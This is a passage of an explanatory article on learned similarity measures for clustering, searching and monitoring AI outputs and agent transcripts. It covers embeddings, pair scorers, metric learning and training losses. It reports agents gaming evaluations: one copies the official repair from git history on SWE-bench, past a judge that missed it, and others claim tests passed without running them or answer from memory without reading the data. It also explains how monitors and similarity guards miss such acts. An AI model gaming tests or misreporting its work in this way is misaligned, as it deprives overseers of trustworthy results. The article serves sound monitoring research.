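# Learned similarity measures for comparing, clustering and monitoring AI outputs

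## What a similarity measure is and why AI outputs are compared with one

A similarity measure is a function that takes two items and returns a number, which is higher when the items are more alike. Here, an item can be a single AI answer, the record of a whole conversation, or the behaviour of an entire model. Developers compare these items mainly because they have far more text than anyone can read. For example, a developer might have a hundred thousand transcripts, which are full text records of conversations or of agents' runs. (An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line.) Some of the transcripts may contain problems, but the developer has no list of what to look for.

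Reading all the transcripts would take too long. A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. Even at 10,000 tokens each, or about 7,500 words, one person reading full time would need about 25 years. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading a sample and choosing part of it deliberately, for example by including successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. This is good advice and it finds common faults, but a fault that occurs in one transcript in a thousand has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random sample of 100.

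### Judges and similarity measures

One way to go further is to check every transcript for faults named in advance. The crudest check is a word search. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know why models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, so they looked for refusals by searching the transcripts for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals but missed some that were clear to a human reader, because models refuse in many ways.

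So developers often give the job to a judge, a language model that receives the transcript and a written description of the faults. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, described the judge its AI centre uses to catch models cheating on tests. Three reviewer models each get information about the intended solution and a rubric of the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to include and exclude. Each returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for any category that applies, and the centre reports a detection when the average reaches 5. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs within five months, and its latest version assigns each interaction a category and a severity level.

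An AI judge can miss faults that nobody has described. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents must repair real software. Some agents ran git log, a command that lists past changes to a codebase, and copied the official repair from the history. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to a judge (Claude Opus 4.6), it passed the action as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they supplied a report describing the exploit. A newer judge might well catch this exploit, but a developer would still have to worry about others that nobody has described yet.

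The alternative starts from the transcripts themselves. A similarity measure scores how alike each pair is, a program uses the scores to work out which transcripts belong together and which stand apart, and a person reads a few from each group to see what they have in common. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring, and they call monitoring with a judge supervised, by analogy with machine learning, where supervised methods learn from labels and unsupervised methods don't.

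*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. One large group consisted of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and from many different accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, so a judge reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But the accounts turned out to be coordinated, which did break the rules, and Anthropic removed them. The method was already cheap in 2024, when an example run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on bioinformatics research, has a case closer to our developer's problem. Clustering revealed agents that had written their answers from memory without opening the data, and so gave the textbook result when the task asked for the result in that dataset.

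A group of similar outputs does not necessarily indicate a fault. *OmicsBench* set three clusters aside because they captured no failure of the agents. Two held tool outages (221 and 158 attempts), and the third mixed attempts that had run out of time with attempts on a single task that used the wrong version of the genome. Grouping also finds only problems that recur. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, which a judge might catch.

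In practice people mix the methods. NIST's rubric has an "other" category for cheating that fits no heading. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests out of real agent sessions, uses a judge to check for 28 predefined families of bad behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, and uses clustering to sort the sessions by domain and task. Transcripts can also be grouped without a similarity score. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a language model summarised 2,981 agent runs without preset categories or information about which runs had succeeded. A model then read the summaries in shuffled batches and named the recurring patterns. Transluce's *Search and clustering*, a manual page for the transcript tool Docent, now advises against its older routine of judging transcripts first and then clustering the matches, and recommends a coding agent that plans the analysis.

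Similarity measures are therefore not the only way to compare outputs, but they can give a number for any pair of items with little computation. A developer can use these numbers to find the ten transcripts nearest to a known bad one, or to test whether this week's outputs lie further from last week's than chance would explain. A list of named patterns is not enough for tasks like these.

### When a dissimilarity is a distance

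Many methods want the number the other way round. A dissimilarity is higher when two items are less alike; if a similarity s never exceeds 1, then 1 − s will do. The word promises nothing more than that. A metric promises a good deal more, and is what mathematicians mean by a distance. A function d is a metric if the following hold for all items x, y and z:

- d(x, x) = 0. An item is at no distance from itself.
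- d(x, y) > 0 whenever x and y are different items.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x). The order of the two makes no difference (symmetry).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y (the triangle inequality).

The triangle inequality is the most useful of these in practice, because it lets a search rule out items without comparing them to the new one. Suppose a new transcript is at distance 10 from a stored transcript P, and another stored transcript, Q, is at distance 2 from P. Then Q must be at least 8 from the new transcript, since otherwise the path to P through Q would be shorter than the direct distance of 10. A search that has already found a transcript at distance 3 can therefore skip Q without measuring its distance to the new transcript. Learned measures sometimes violate the inequality, in which case the skipped transcript might have been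 the closest one.

A pseudometric is like a metric, except that two different items may be at distance zero. Developers often want this property. For example, Zhong and colleagues had a language model summarise each agent action before they compared the actions, and instructed it to write near-identical summaries for the same act in two different codebases. When two summaries are identical, the distance is zero even though the actions differ.

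### Encoders, cosine similarity and pair scorers

There are two common ways to compute a number from a pair of texts. The first uses an encoder, a model that turns each item into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the item's embedding. (Researchers also use "embedding" to mean an arrangement of a whole set of items as points in space.) Baidya (2026) describes the steps in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*. The model splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that also reflects the surrounding tokens, and pools these into a single vector, for example by averaging. The resulting vector can be long; Zhong and colleagues used 3,072 numbers for each action summary.

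To compare two embeddings, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them, their cosine similarity. One multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the inner product, and then divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Let u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2). The inner product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine similarity is therefore 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

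Only direction counts. Multiply u by ten and its similarity to v is still 8/9, while (1, 2, 2) and (10, 20, 20) have similarity 1 despite being different vectors. The angle between non-zero vectors is thus a pseudometric and not a metric. (The popular "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, is not even that, because it can break the triangle inequality.)

Cosine similarity is also an example of a kernel: a similarity measure that equals an inner product of vectors in some space. Shrink each embedding to length 1, and the inner product is the cosine. For other kernels the space may have infinitely many dimensions, and nobody needs to write the vectors down. It is enough that they exist, because any kernel k then brings a distance with it:

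d(x, y)² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

For the two vectors above, d² = 1 + 1 − 16/9 = 2/9, so d is about 0.47. This is the straight-line distance between u and v once both are scaled to length 1, so d obeys the triangle inequality. Two different items can still have distance 0 if they share a vector, so d is a pseudometric.

The second way to get a number is to use a pair scorer, a model that reads two items together and outputs their similarity without producing a vector for either. A pair scorer can check one text against the details of the other. An encoder processes each text separately, so the details its vector keeps can't depend on what the text will be compared with. In the technical literature, encoders are usually called bi-encoders, and pair scorers are usually called cross-encoders or rerankers. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) introduces models of both types.

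A pair scorer needs far more computation than an encoder. *ADAPT* (2026), which is about routing requests to the right service, describes both procedures. An encoder processes each service description once and then needs one pass per request, whereas a pair scorer needs one pass per description for every request. Our hundred thousand transcripts make about five billion pairs. At a hundredth of a second per pass, an encoder would process the transcripts in 17 minutes, leaving only simple arithmetic to compute the cosines, while a pair scorer would take about a year and a half. Search systems therefore commonly use an encoder to pick a short list and a pair scorer only to re-rank it.

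### What clustering and search take as input

The grouping itself is the work of standard algorithms, and they do not all need the same thing.

k-means takes a list of vectors and a number k, the number of clusters wanted. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. A table of pairwise scores is not enough for it, because it has to compute averages, and two transcripts have no average until an encoder has turned them into vectors. Clio runs k-means on embeddings of short descriptions of each conversation. Every item lands in some cluster, however badly it fits, and Tamkin and colleagues list poor groupings of rare topics among the system's limitations.

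HDBSCAN is a density-based method that looks for crowded regions separated by emptier space. It takes distances, computed from vectors or supplied as a table, and a minimum cluster size instead of k. Roughly, it measures how crowded an item's surroundings are by the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour, builds a tree of groups that split apart as the permitted distance shrinks, and keeps the groups that persist longest. Items outside crowded regions stay unassigned, which helps in finding unusual items. The best minimum size can vary widely between datasets. When Zhong and colleagues tried HDBSCAN on two-dimensional points from three sets of agent runs, the best values were 128, 256 and 2. They could find these values only because they already knew which actions were bad.

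Nearest-neighbour search takes one item, a collection, and a similarity or dissimilarity, and returns the few members of the collection closest to the item, without forming groups. Exact search compares the item with every member, which Baidya calls infeasible once a collection reaches millions. Approximate search examines only a small part of the collection. One popular index links each vector to a few of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the target. The results are very likely, but not certain, to be the true nearest neighbours.

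None of these algorithms can make up for a bad similarity measure. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013) made this point about k-means and nearest-neighbour methods in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, well before the current language models. They write that general-purpose measures, such as cosine similarity, often fail to capture what is specific to the data. Their remedy is to learn the measure from examples of what should count as alike.

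### Outputs, transcripts and whole models

The choice of input matters a good deal. The simplest input is a single output, which can be one answer, one message, or one action by an agent. Whole transcripts are harder because encoders cut off any text beyond a maximum length. Someone must first summarise a long transcript or split it up, and so has to decide what to discard.

Comparing two models requires collecting many outputs from each and comparing the collections. Suppose two models both answer a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. An answer from the first matches an answer from the second only half the time, even though the models behave identically on this question. Dubois and colleagues similarly distinguish between signals in a message, in a transcript, and in a population of transcripts. For instance, determining whether agents that reason at greater length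 succeed more often requires more than one transcript.

A similarity measure may not track the kind of likeness its user cares about. Zhong and colleagues summarised agents' actions first because they worried that the raw text would group by codebase rather than by what the agent was trying to do. Without the summaries, the first confirmed case of cheating in one set of runs fell from about third to about thirty-first in the reviewer's queue. Baidya reports a similar problem in search, where models trained to match sentences with the same meaning do much worse at finding the passage that answers a question.

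Whether the number behaves like a distance is a separate question from whether it is useful. A function that returns 0 for identical transcripts and 1 for any two that differ satisfies every axiom of a metric but is useless for grouping. A pair scorer might agree with careful human readers about nearly every pair and still give (x, y) and (y, x) different scores, which a metric does not allow.

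## What is compared: words, meanings, actions

Choosing a similarity measure means choosing which differences to ignore. A measure is invariant to a change if the change does not affect the score. For example, a measure that first converts both texts to lower case is invariant to capitalisation. Some invariance is necessary because two runs of an agent are almost never identical. But invariance can also hide a difference that a developer wanted to find.

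In an invented example, a user twice asks an agent to look up Alice and email her that a meeting has moved to 3pm. Both times the agent calls a contacts tool and then an email tool. In the first run it searches for "Alice" and gives the email the subject "Meeting"; in the second it searches for "alice" and writes "Meeting update". The email's address and body are the same in both runs. The agent finishes the first run with "I've emailed Alice about the new time" and the second with "Done! She knows it's at 3pm". The runs use the same tools in the same order, but their final wording is quite different.

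### Words and meanings

The simplest measures compare strings of characters. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. String kernels count the short runs of characters that two texts share. The Jaccard index compares sets. For two texts, it can be the number of distinct words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. "Withhold the study drug" and its opposite, "administer the study drug", share three words out of five, so their index is 0.6. "Do not give them the medicine" means much the same as the first instruction but shares only one word of nine with it, so their index is 0.11, far lower than for the opposite instruction.

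Embedding similarity can miss a reversal of meaning, even though encoders learn about meaning as well as spelling. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing as the original. It raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between their embeddings fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold" to "administer" in a sentence about a study drug left the cosine at 0.96. In the test, the guard approved all 56 edits that broke the meaning, along with all 15 faithful rewrites.

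Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing nearly every word, so a test built from natural examples mixes up meaning with wording. Frias therefore wrote both reversals and restatements in close and distant wording. Each encoder's score was its AUROC, here the chance that it rates a random restatement as more similar to the original than a random reversal, where 0.5 is chance level. Among closely worded pairs, the best two of nine encoder set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90. The guard's own encoder was near chance on the balanced test.

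The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, but they suggest that the better encoders can detect a reversal in meaning when the amount of rewording is held fixed. In practice the amount of rewording varies, and the guard still performed at chance when it used one of the better encoders. Other methods avoid cosine similarity by asking a model whether each answer entails the other. Developers can also use instructions to make the comparison ignore chosen differences, as Zhong and colleagues did when they had a model summarise each action before embedding it.

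### Tool calls and their order

An agent's record also contains actions, and a measure can drop the prose and compare only those. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, applied edit distance to lists of tool names. For two runs a and b, the tool sequence similarity is

1 − (edit distance between the lists) / (length of the longer list)

The two emails to Alice have the same list, so they score 1. A separate score compares the arguments, the values the agent passed to each tool. It takes the Jaccard index of the argument settings at each step and averages over the steps. The first step scores 0 because "Alice" and "alice" do not match. In the second, the address and body match but the subjects differ, so the emails share two of four distinct settings and the step scores 0.5. The average is 0.25. The final messages are not identical, so they score 0 on exact match. The same pair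 therefore scores 1, 0.25 or 0, depending on the level.

Real agents show the same pattern. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. On average, repeated runs scored 0.87 for consistency of tool order and 0.69 for consistency of arguments, and their final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where tool order was most consistent and 61.2% where it was least consistent. Consistency of arguments was not significantly related to success. The marking scheme partly explains the link between consistent tool order and success, because it counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every required tool.

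*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking and training agents, combines tools and arguments in one edit distance. An extra, missing or wrong tool adds 1 to the distance, and the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. The two emails to Alice are at distance 1 by this measure. But an unnecessary calendar lookup adds 1 while sending the email to the wrong person adds only 0.5, so a developer worried about leaks would want different weights.

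### Kimi-K2 and Claude

Agents also resemble each other because tasks require certain actions. Any agent that cancels a flight, for example, has to call the cancellation tool. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this required similarity to find out whether some models had picked up their habits from others. They ran 18 models from eight providers on simulated customer service tasks, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and compared every model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode.

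Their action graph similarity (AGS) starts from a graph of the tool calls in a run. Some arrows link each call to the next in time; others link a call to a later one that used its result. AGS is the average of three scores:

- Optional tool choice. A tool is mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded used it, and optional if only some did. The score is the share of optional tools on which two models made the same choice, either to use the tool or to skip it.
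- Sequence. Three rates describe each run: how often the agent reads data just after changing something, how often it does so just before, and how often it retries a tool after an error. The score is the cosine between the two sets of rates.
- Dependencies. This is again a cosine between three numbers: the share of calls that use earlier results, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed at least two later calls.

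When Yang and colleagues put the mandatory tools back in, the tool-choice scores of models from other providers rose by 12.2 percentage points on average.

Response pattern similarity (RPS) measures how similar the agents' prose is. A language model assigns each message to one of five stages: identifying the customer, asking for missing details, carrying out the task, seeking confirmation, and reporting the result. For each stage that two agents share, a judge model compares their wording, their structure and the way their stated reasoning leads to actions, then gives an overall score from 1 to 5. RPS is the average of these scores. In a sample of 50 comparisons, two judge models gave the same score in 46% of cases and came within one point of each other in 94%.

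| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Optional tools | Sequence | Dependencies | AGS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than Anthropic's other models did on the scores for optional tools and dependencies, but not on the sequence score or either overall measure. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude and Kimi-K2 both began by looking the customer up by email, which the task did not require, while GPT-5 immediately searched by name and postcode.

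Kimi-K2's lead over the Anthropic models is small, and its 1.6-point lead over Opus 4.1 could be noise. Its optional-tool score ranged from 83.5% to 88.0% on a set of 50 tasks when Yang and colleagues varied only the randomness of its sampling. The dependency score is also easy to do well on, because a chain's length can be several times larger than the two shares, which never exceed 1, and so it dominates the cosine. For example, runs with values (0.5, 3, 0.2) and (0.9, 5, 0.6) have a similarity above 0.99, even though one reuses results far more than the other.

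The resemblance could come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. To test whether AGS can detect this, Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 of Claude's runs. Its AGS with Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its AGS with DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied no training data, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. By a standard graph edit distance, the model moved towards both by nearly the same amount. This is good evidence for AGS, though it comes from only one student and one teacher. However, the dependency score rose with both models (by 0.27 for Claude and 0.16 for R1), and so did RPS. Kimi-K2's 94.7% on dependencies is therefore weak evidence of which model was its teacher.

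A model might also score high because it behaves like agents in general. Yang and colleagues checked this on 50 tasks by using GPT-5 instead of Claude as the reference. Kimi-K2's AGS was 76.1% with GPT-5 and 81.9% with Claude, so it does not resemble all agents equally. However, all eight models tested were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, and the gap was larger for DeepSeek-R1 (77.9% with Claude and 70.1% with GPT-5) than for Kimi-K2. Many developers may have trained on Claude's outputs, or GPT-5 may be unusual. Similar training tasks could also produce similar habits without any copying.

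Similarity scores cannot establish whether a company had access to another's model, so evidence about distillation has to come partly from other sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The wider question of distillation remains in dispute. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers have pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims about a later Moonshot model.

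### Commands, files and hosts

A list of tool calls can leave out most of what an agent did. If the agent runs a script, the transcript records one command but not the files the script opened. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another computer. In one run, a single step in the transcript covered 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of publications.

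AgentSpy turns these records into a star graph. The run sits at the centre, and each command, file or host (a computer on the network) that the agent used is a point joined to it, with a count of how often the agent used it. To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts for each type of resource into proportions and computes a weighted Jaccard index:

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

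Here pₐ(r) is resource r's share of the total in run a, and each sum covers all resources of one type. Suppose one run makes 5/6 of its connections to Crossref and 1/6 to another host, and a second run splits its connections evenly between the two. The smaller shares add up to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and the larger ones to 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the similarity is 0.5. The overall score averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

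In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. Two of its runs passed all nine tests, so they would be identical under a measure based on results. Their similarity was 0.74 on files and 0.67 on hosts, but only 0.36 on commands. One run searched the web with a command-line tool that the other never used, and those searches failed.

The star graph discards the order of events, and the proportions discard their total number. Rare events also barely change the proportions. Suppose one run connects to Crossref 200 times, while another connects to Crossref 199 times and once to a stranger's server, where it uploads a private key. The host similarity is 199/201, or 0.99. AgentSpy checks for such acts separately, using fixed rules that can raise an alarm over a single system call.

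To test the similarity score, Bühler and colleagues ran each of three models three times on each of 77 tasks. They compared sets of three runs of one task with sets in which one or two runs came from a different task. The same-task set had the higher similarity in 92.2% of comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed ones. The test was fairly easy, because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most, and different tasks tend to involve different files. The test does not show how well the score distinguishes between two strategies for the same task.

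### Separating a model's habits from its harness

Bühler and colleagues used the same harness for every model. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, and it can change behaviour a great deal. When Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude from a minimal harness to OpenHands, which tells agents to use efficient tools, the models' agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76, though on only 14 tasks. To account for this, researchers can compare combinations of model and harness, as *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) does, or estimate the harness's effect and subtract it.

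Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, took the second approach. They collected 345,667 public trajectories (records of agents' actions and observations) and selected 27,803 for analysis, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task. From each they computed 318 features. Of these, 211 describe actions, such as the share of planning or how often planning follows evaluation, and 107 describe word use. For each feature they fitted the model

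feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and then subtracted the task and harness effects. If a harness adds 0.2 to the share of planning, for example, each run in that harness loses 0.2. The model effect has to be in the formula, because otherwise a harness used mostly by one model would absorb that model's habits. Zhao and colleagues also dropped harnesses that had run only one model. The method does assume that a harness shifts every model equally. If OpenHands makes GPT-5 plan more and leaves Claude unchanged, the subtraction will be wrong for both.

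Zhao and colleagues then applied three filters. The first kept 179 features that had similar values when they split a model's runs on a task into random halves. The second kept the 118 that also ranked models somewhat consistently across tasks. The third kept the 79 with at least 10% of their remaining variation between models rather than between runs of the same model. The 10% threshold is low, and even the most distinctive feature, the use of "we", reached only 49%. A model's habits show up in averages over many runs, but a single run may be weak evidence of which model produced it.

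Zhao and colleagues reduced the 79 features to six factors. The two based on actions, which they call planful and deliberate, reappeared each time they left out one of the 12 task types and repeated the analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

The weak point is the action labels, which a language model assigned. On a sample of 56 steps, its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was even lower for planning (0.22) and reasoning (0.14), the two labels that the planful and deliberate factors mainly depend on. Part of an apparent habit of planning may therefore come from sentences that the model wrongly labelled as plans.

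## How a similarity function is learned

AgentLTL's edit distance counts a wrong tool twice as much as a wrong argument. Its designers chose those weights, and it isn't obvious which weights would suit a developer who worries about leaks. Similarity learning replaces this guesswork with examples. People or test results show which items should count as alike, and a training algorithm adjusts the measure to fit these examples as closely as possible.

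### The simplest learned distance

Suppose a developer describes each agent run by two numbers: its failed tool calls and its length in thousands of words. Two runs differ by 3 on the first and by 4 on the second, so the straight-line distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Most of this comes from length, which may not matter. The Mahalanobis distance can correct for that with a matrix of weights, M:

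d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y))

If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the distance is still 5. Lowering the weight on length to 0.25 reduces the distance to √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, and a weight of zero reduces it to 3. The entries off the diagonal adjust for combinations of features, for instance by discounting extra length in a run that also has extra failures. According to Bellet and colleagues, most methods of this type choose M to fit a list of constraints, such as that two runs belong together or that one run is closer to a second than to a third.

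M has to be positive semidefinite so that the quantity under the root is never negative. Every such M equals LᵀL for some matrix L, and d is then the straight-line distance between Lx and Ly, as *metric-learn* (2019), the paper behind a Python library, points out. Learning M therefore amounts to learning a linear transformation of the points and then measuring ordinary distance, so the triangle inequality holds automatically. Two different runs can still be at distance zero, as happens here when they differ only in length and length has no weight, so d is in general a pseudometric.

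The same formula works on embeddings, but for vectors of 3,072 numbers, M has about 4.7 million free entries, and few developers have enough labels to fit them. One remedy is to give L only ten rows, which leaves 30,720 numbers to learn and shortens every vector to ten entries. A trained encoder replaces L with a neural network, which can learn nonlinear transformations as well as linear ones.

### From labels to a loss

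Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the current similarity function disagrees with the labels. The algorithm repeatedly changes the function's parameters to reduce the loss. Which loss to use depends on the form of the labels.

The most informative label is a score for each pair. The STS Benchmark, for example, contains 8,628 pairs of sentences that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Reimers and Gurevych trained an early sentence encoder on such ratings by regression (*Sentence-BERT*, 2019), using the squared difference between the rescaled rating and the cosine of the two sentences' embeddings as the loss. If people rate a pair 4 out of 5, which rescales to 0.8, and the cosine is 0.6, the loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

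Labeling two items as the same or different is easier than scoring how similar they are. The contrastive loss uses these labels to pull "same" pairs together and push "different" pairs apart. In one common form, a "same" pair at distance d adds d² to the loss, and a "different" pair adds max(0, m − d)², where m is a margin. With m = 1, a "different" pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.36, while one at distance 1.2 adds nothing. Without the margin, training could reduce the loss forever by moving different items further apart.

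A triplet says that A is closer to B than to C. This needs no agreement about how close is close enough. The triplet loss is

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin)

Suppose d(A, B) = 0.6, d(A, C) = 0.7 and the margin is 0.3. The loss is then 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2. A is already closer to B than to C, but only by 0.1, and the loss stays above zero until the gap reaches 0.3. Many triplets reach that gap early in training and then contribute nothing. *FaceNet* (2015), which introduced a face recognition system trained with squared distances, therefore stresses selecting hard triplets.

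Triplets can also be built without human labels. Reimers and Gurevych used about 1.8 million from Wikipedia, each with two sentences from one section of an article and a third from another section. In 80% of test triplets, the trained encoder placed a sentence closer to the one from its own section than to the third, compared with 65% for a method that averages word vectors. A developer could similarly build triplets of agent runs from two runs of one task and one run of another. However, this would mostly train the measure to recognise tasks, which would not help much in finding misbehaviour.

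Current text encoders mostly learn from a softmax over a batch, a loss known as InfoNCE. For each item, the batch contains one text that should match it (the positive) and many that should not (the negatives). With s for cosine similarity, the loss is

−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to the positive and the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. The temperature τ sets how large a lead the positive needs. Suppose the positive has cosine 0.8 and two negatives have 0.7 and 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35, so training continues to separate them. At τ = 0.01, the value used for *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of encoders for scientific text, the fraction exceeds 0.9999 and the loss is almost zero. The first negative can therefore keep a cosine of 0.7.

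The negatives are usually just the positives of the other items in the batch, so they take almost no extra work to obtain. Some may be false negatives, meaning they are actually similar to the item they are contrasted with. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that this is likely in large batches and narrow domains, and agent transcripts from a single product are a narrow domain. If five runs in a batch made the same mistake, training would push them apart. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) masked suspected false negatives in the first stage of training and replaced the batch negatives with fixed groups of eight candidates in later stages.

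The softmax also rewards ranking texts well more than judging a single pair correctly. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) compares two ways of using hard negatives, which are texts that look similar but should count as different. Adding them to the softmax gave slightly better search results than giving each its own yes-or-no loss. But the AUROC for pairs was 0.058 lower, and 0.182 lower on a test with negated sentences, because each hard negative counts for less in the softmax as the batch grows. A developer who wants to detect when "withhold" has been changed to "administer" would do better with the separate loss.

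Finally, labels may describe single items, such as whether each run passed its test. Training can then move runs with the same outcome closer together, as in Precog-RM, the last example in this discussion of methods.

### Encoders and pair scorers

All of these losses can train an encoder, and the first two can also train a pair scorer. To compare n items, an encoder needs n passes and a pair scorer needs n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2. According to Reimers and Gurevych, finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a pair scorer 49,995,000 passes, or about 65 hours on a V100 graphics card. Encoding the sentences takes about 5 seconds. Newer hardware is faster, but doubling the collection still quadruples the pair scorer's work. If the scorer gives different answers for (x, y) and (y, x), scoring both orders doubles the number of passes.

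The pair scorer's extra computation helps most on unfamiliar material. Reimers and Gurevych trained a pair scorer and an encoder on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the test arguments came from the same topics as the training data, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for the pair scorer and 0.74 for the encoder. When the test topic was left out of training, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.51. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the larger gap to the pair scorer's word-by-word comparison of the two arguments. These models were small by today's standards, but the result may still be relevant to a developer looking for new kinds of behaviour, who also has to compare unfamiliar material.

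Geometry also limits what encoders can express. If three items A, B and C lie on a line in that order, no point on the line has A and C as its two nearest items, because B is never the furthest of the three. In a plane, the items can form a triangle, which removes the problem, but more items require more dimensions.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that, for every set of k items out of n, some query scores each member of the set at least 2γ above every other item. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

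d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. Take two different sets, S and T, with an item i that is only in S and an item j that is only in T. The query for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T does the reverse, which is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more queries than that.

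There are C(100, 2) = 4,950 possible pairs from 100 items. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 8.51/2.40 = 3.5, so the vectors need at least four dimensions. For sets of 1,000 from our hundred thousand transcripts, the bound is 2,334 dimensions. Real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues needed about 18 dimensions to get every pair from 100 items right when they adjusted the vectors directly, with no text to encode.

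This limit matters less for clustering, since a developer with one fixed idea of similarity doesn't need every possible set. It matters more when that idea changes with each request, for example "runs that touched payroll and then failed". A pair scorer isn't subject to the limit because it doesn't assign each item a vector, although its scores may still happen to fit some arrangement of vectors.

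### Comparing judges with experts

A language-model judge can score the similarity of two texts without further training, and its prompt can specify which kind of similarity matters. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges agree with experts about whether texts contain the same ideas. The texts were comments by teachers and language models, either on pupils' reasoning in mathematics lessons or on student essays.

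The experts saw three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most. Nam and colleagues chose this design because people find it hard to rate similarity consistently on a fixed scale. Ten mathematics educators completed 640 of these tasks and seven English teachers completed 458. The judge answered the same question five times per triplet, which gave each comment a probability of being the odd one out.

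Embeddings only score pairs, so Nam and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities. Their formula is equivalent to

P(A is the odd one out) = s(B, C) / [s(A, B) + s(A, C) + s(B, C)]

They then used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for perfect agreement and at most 1, to measure how far each method's probabilities were from the experts' answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Essays |
|---|---|---|
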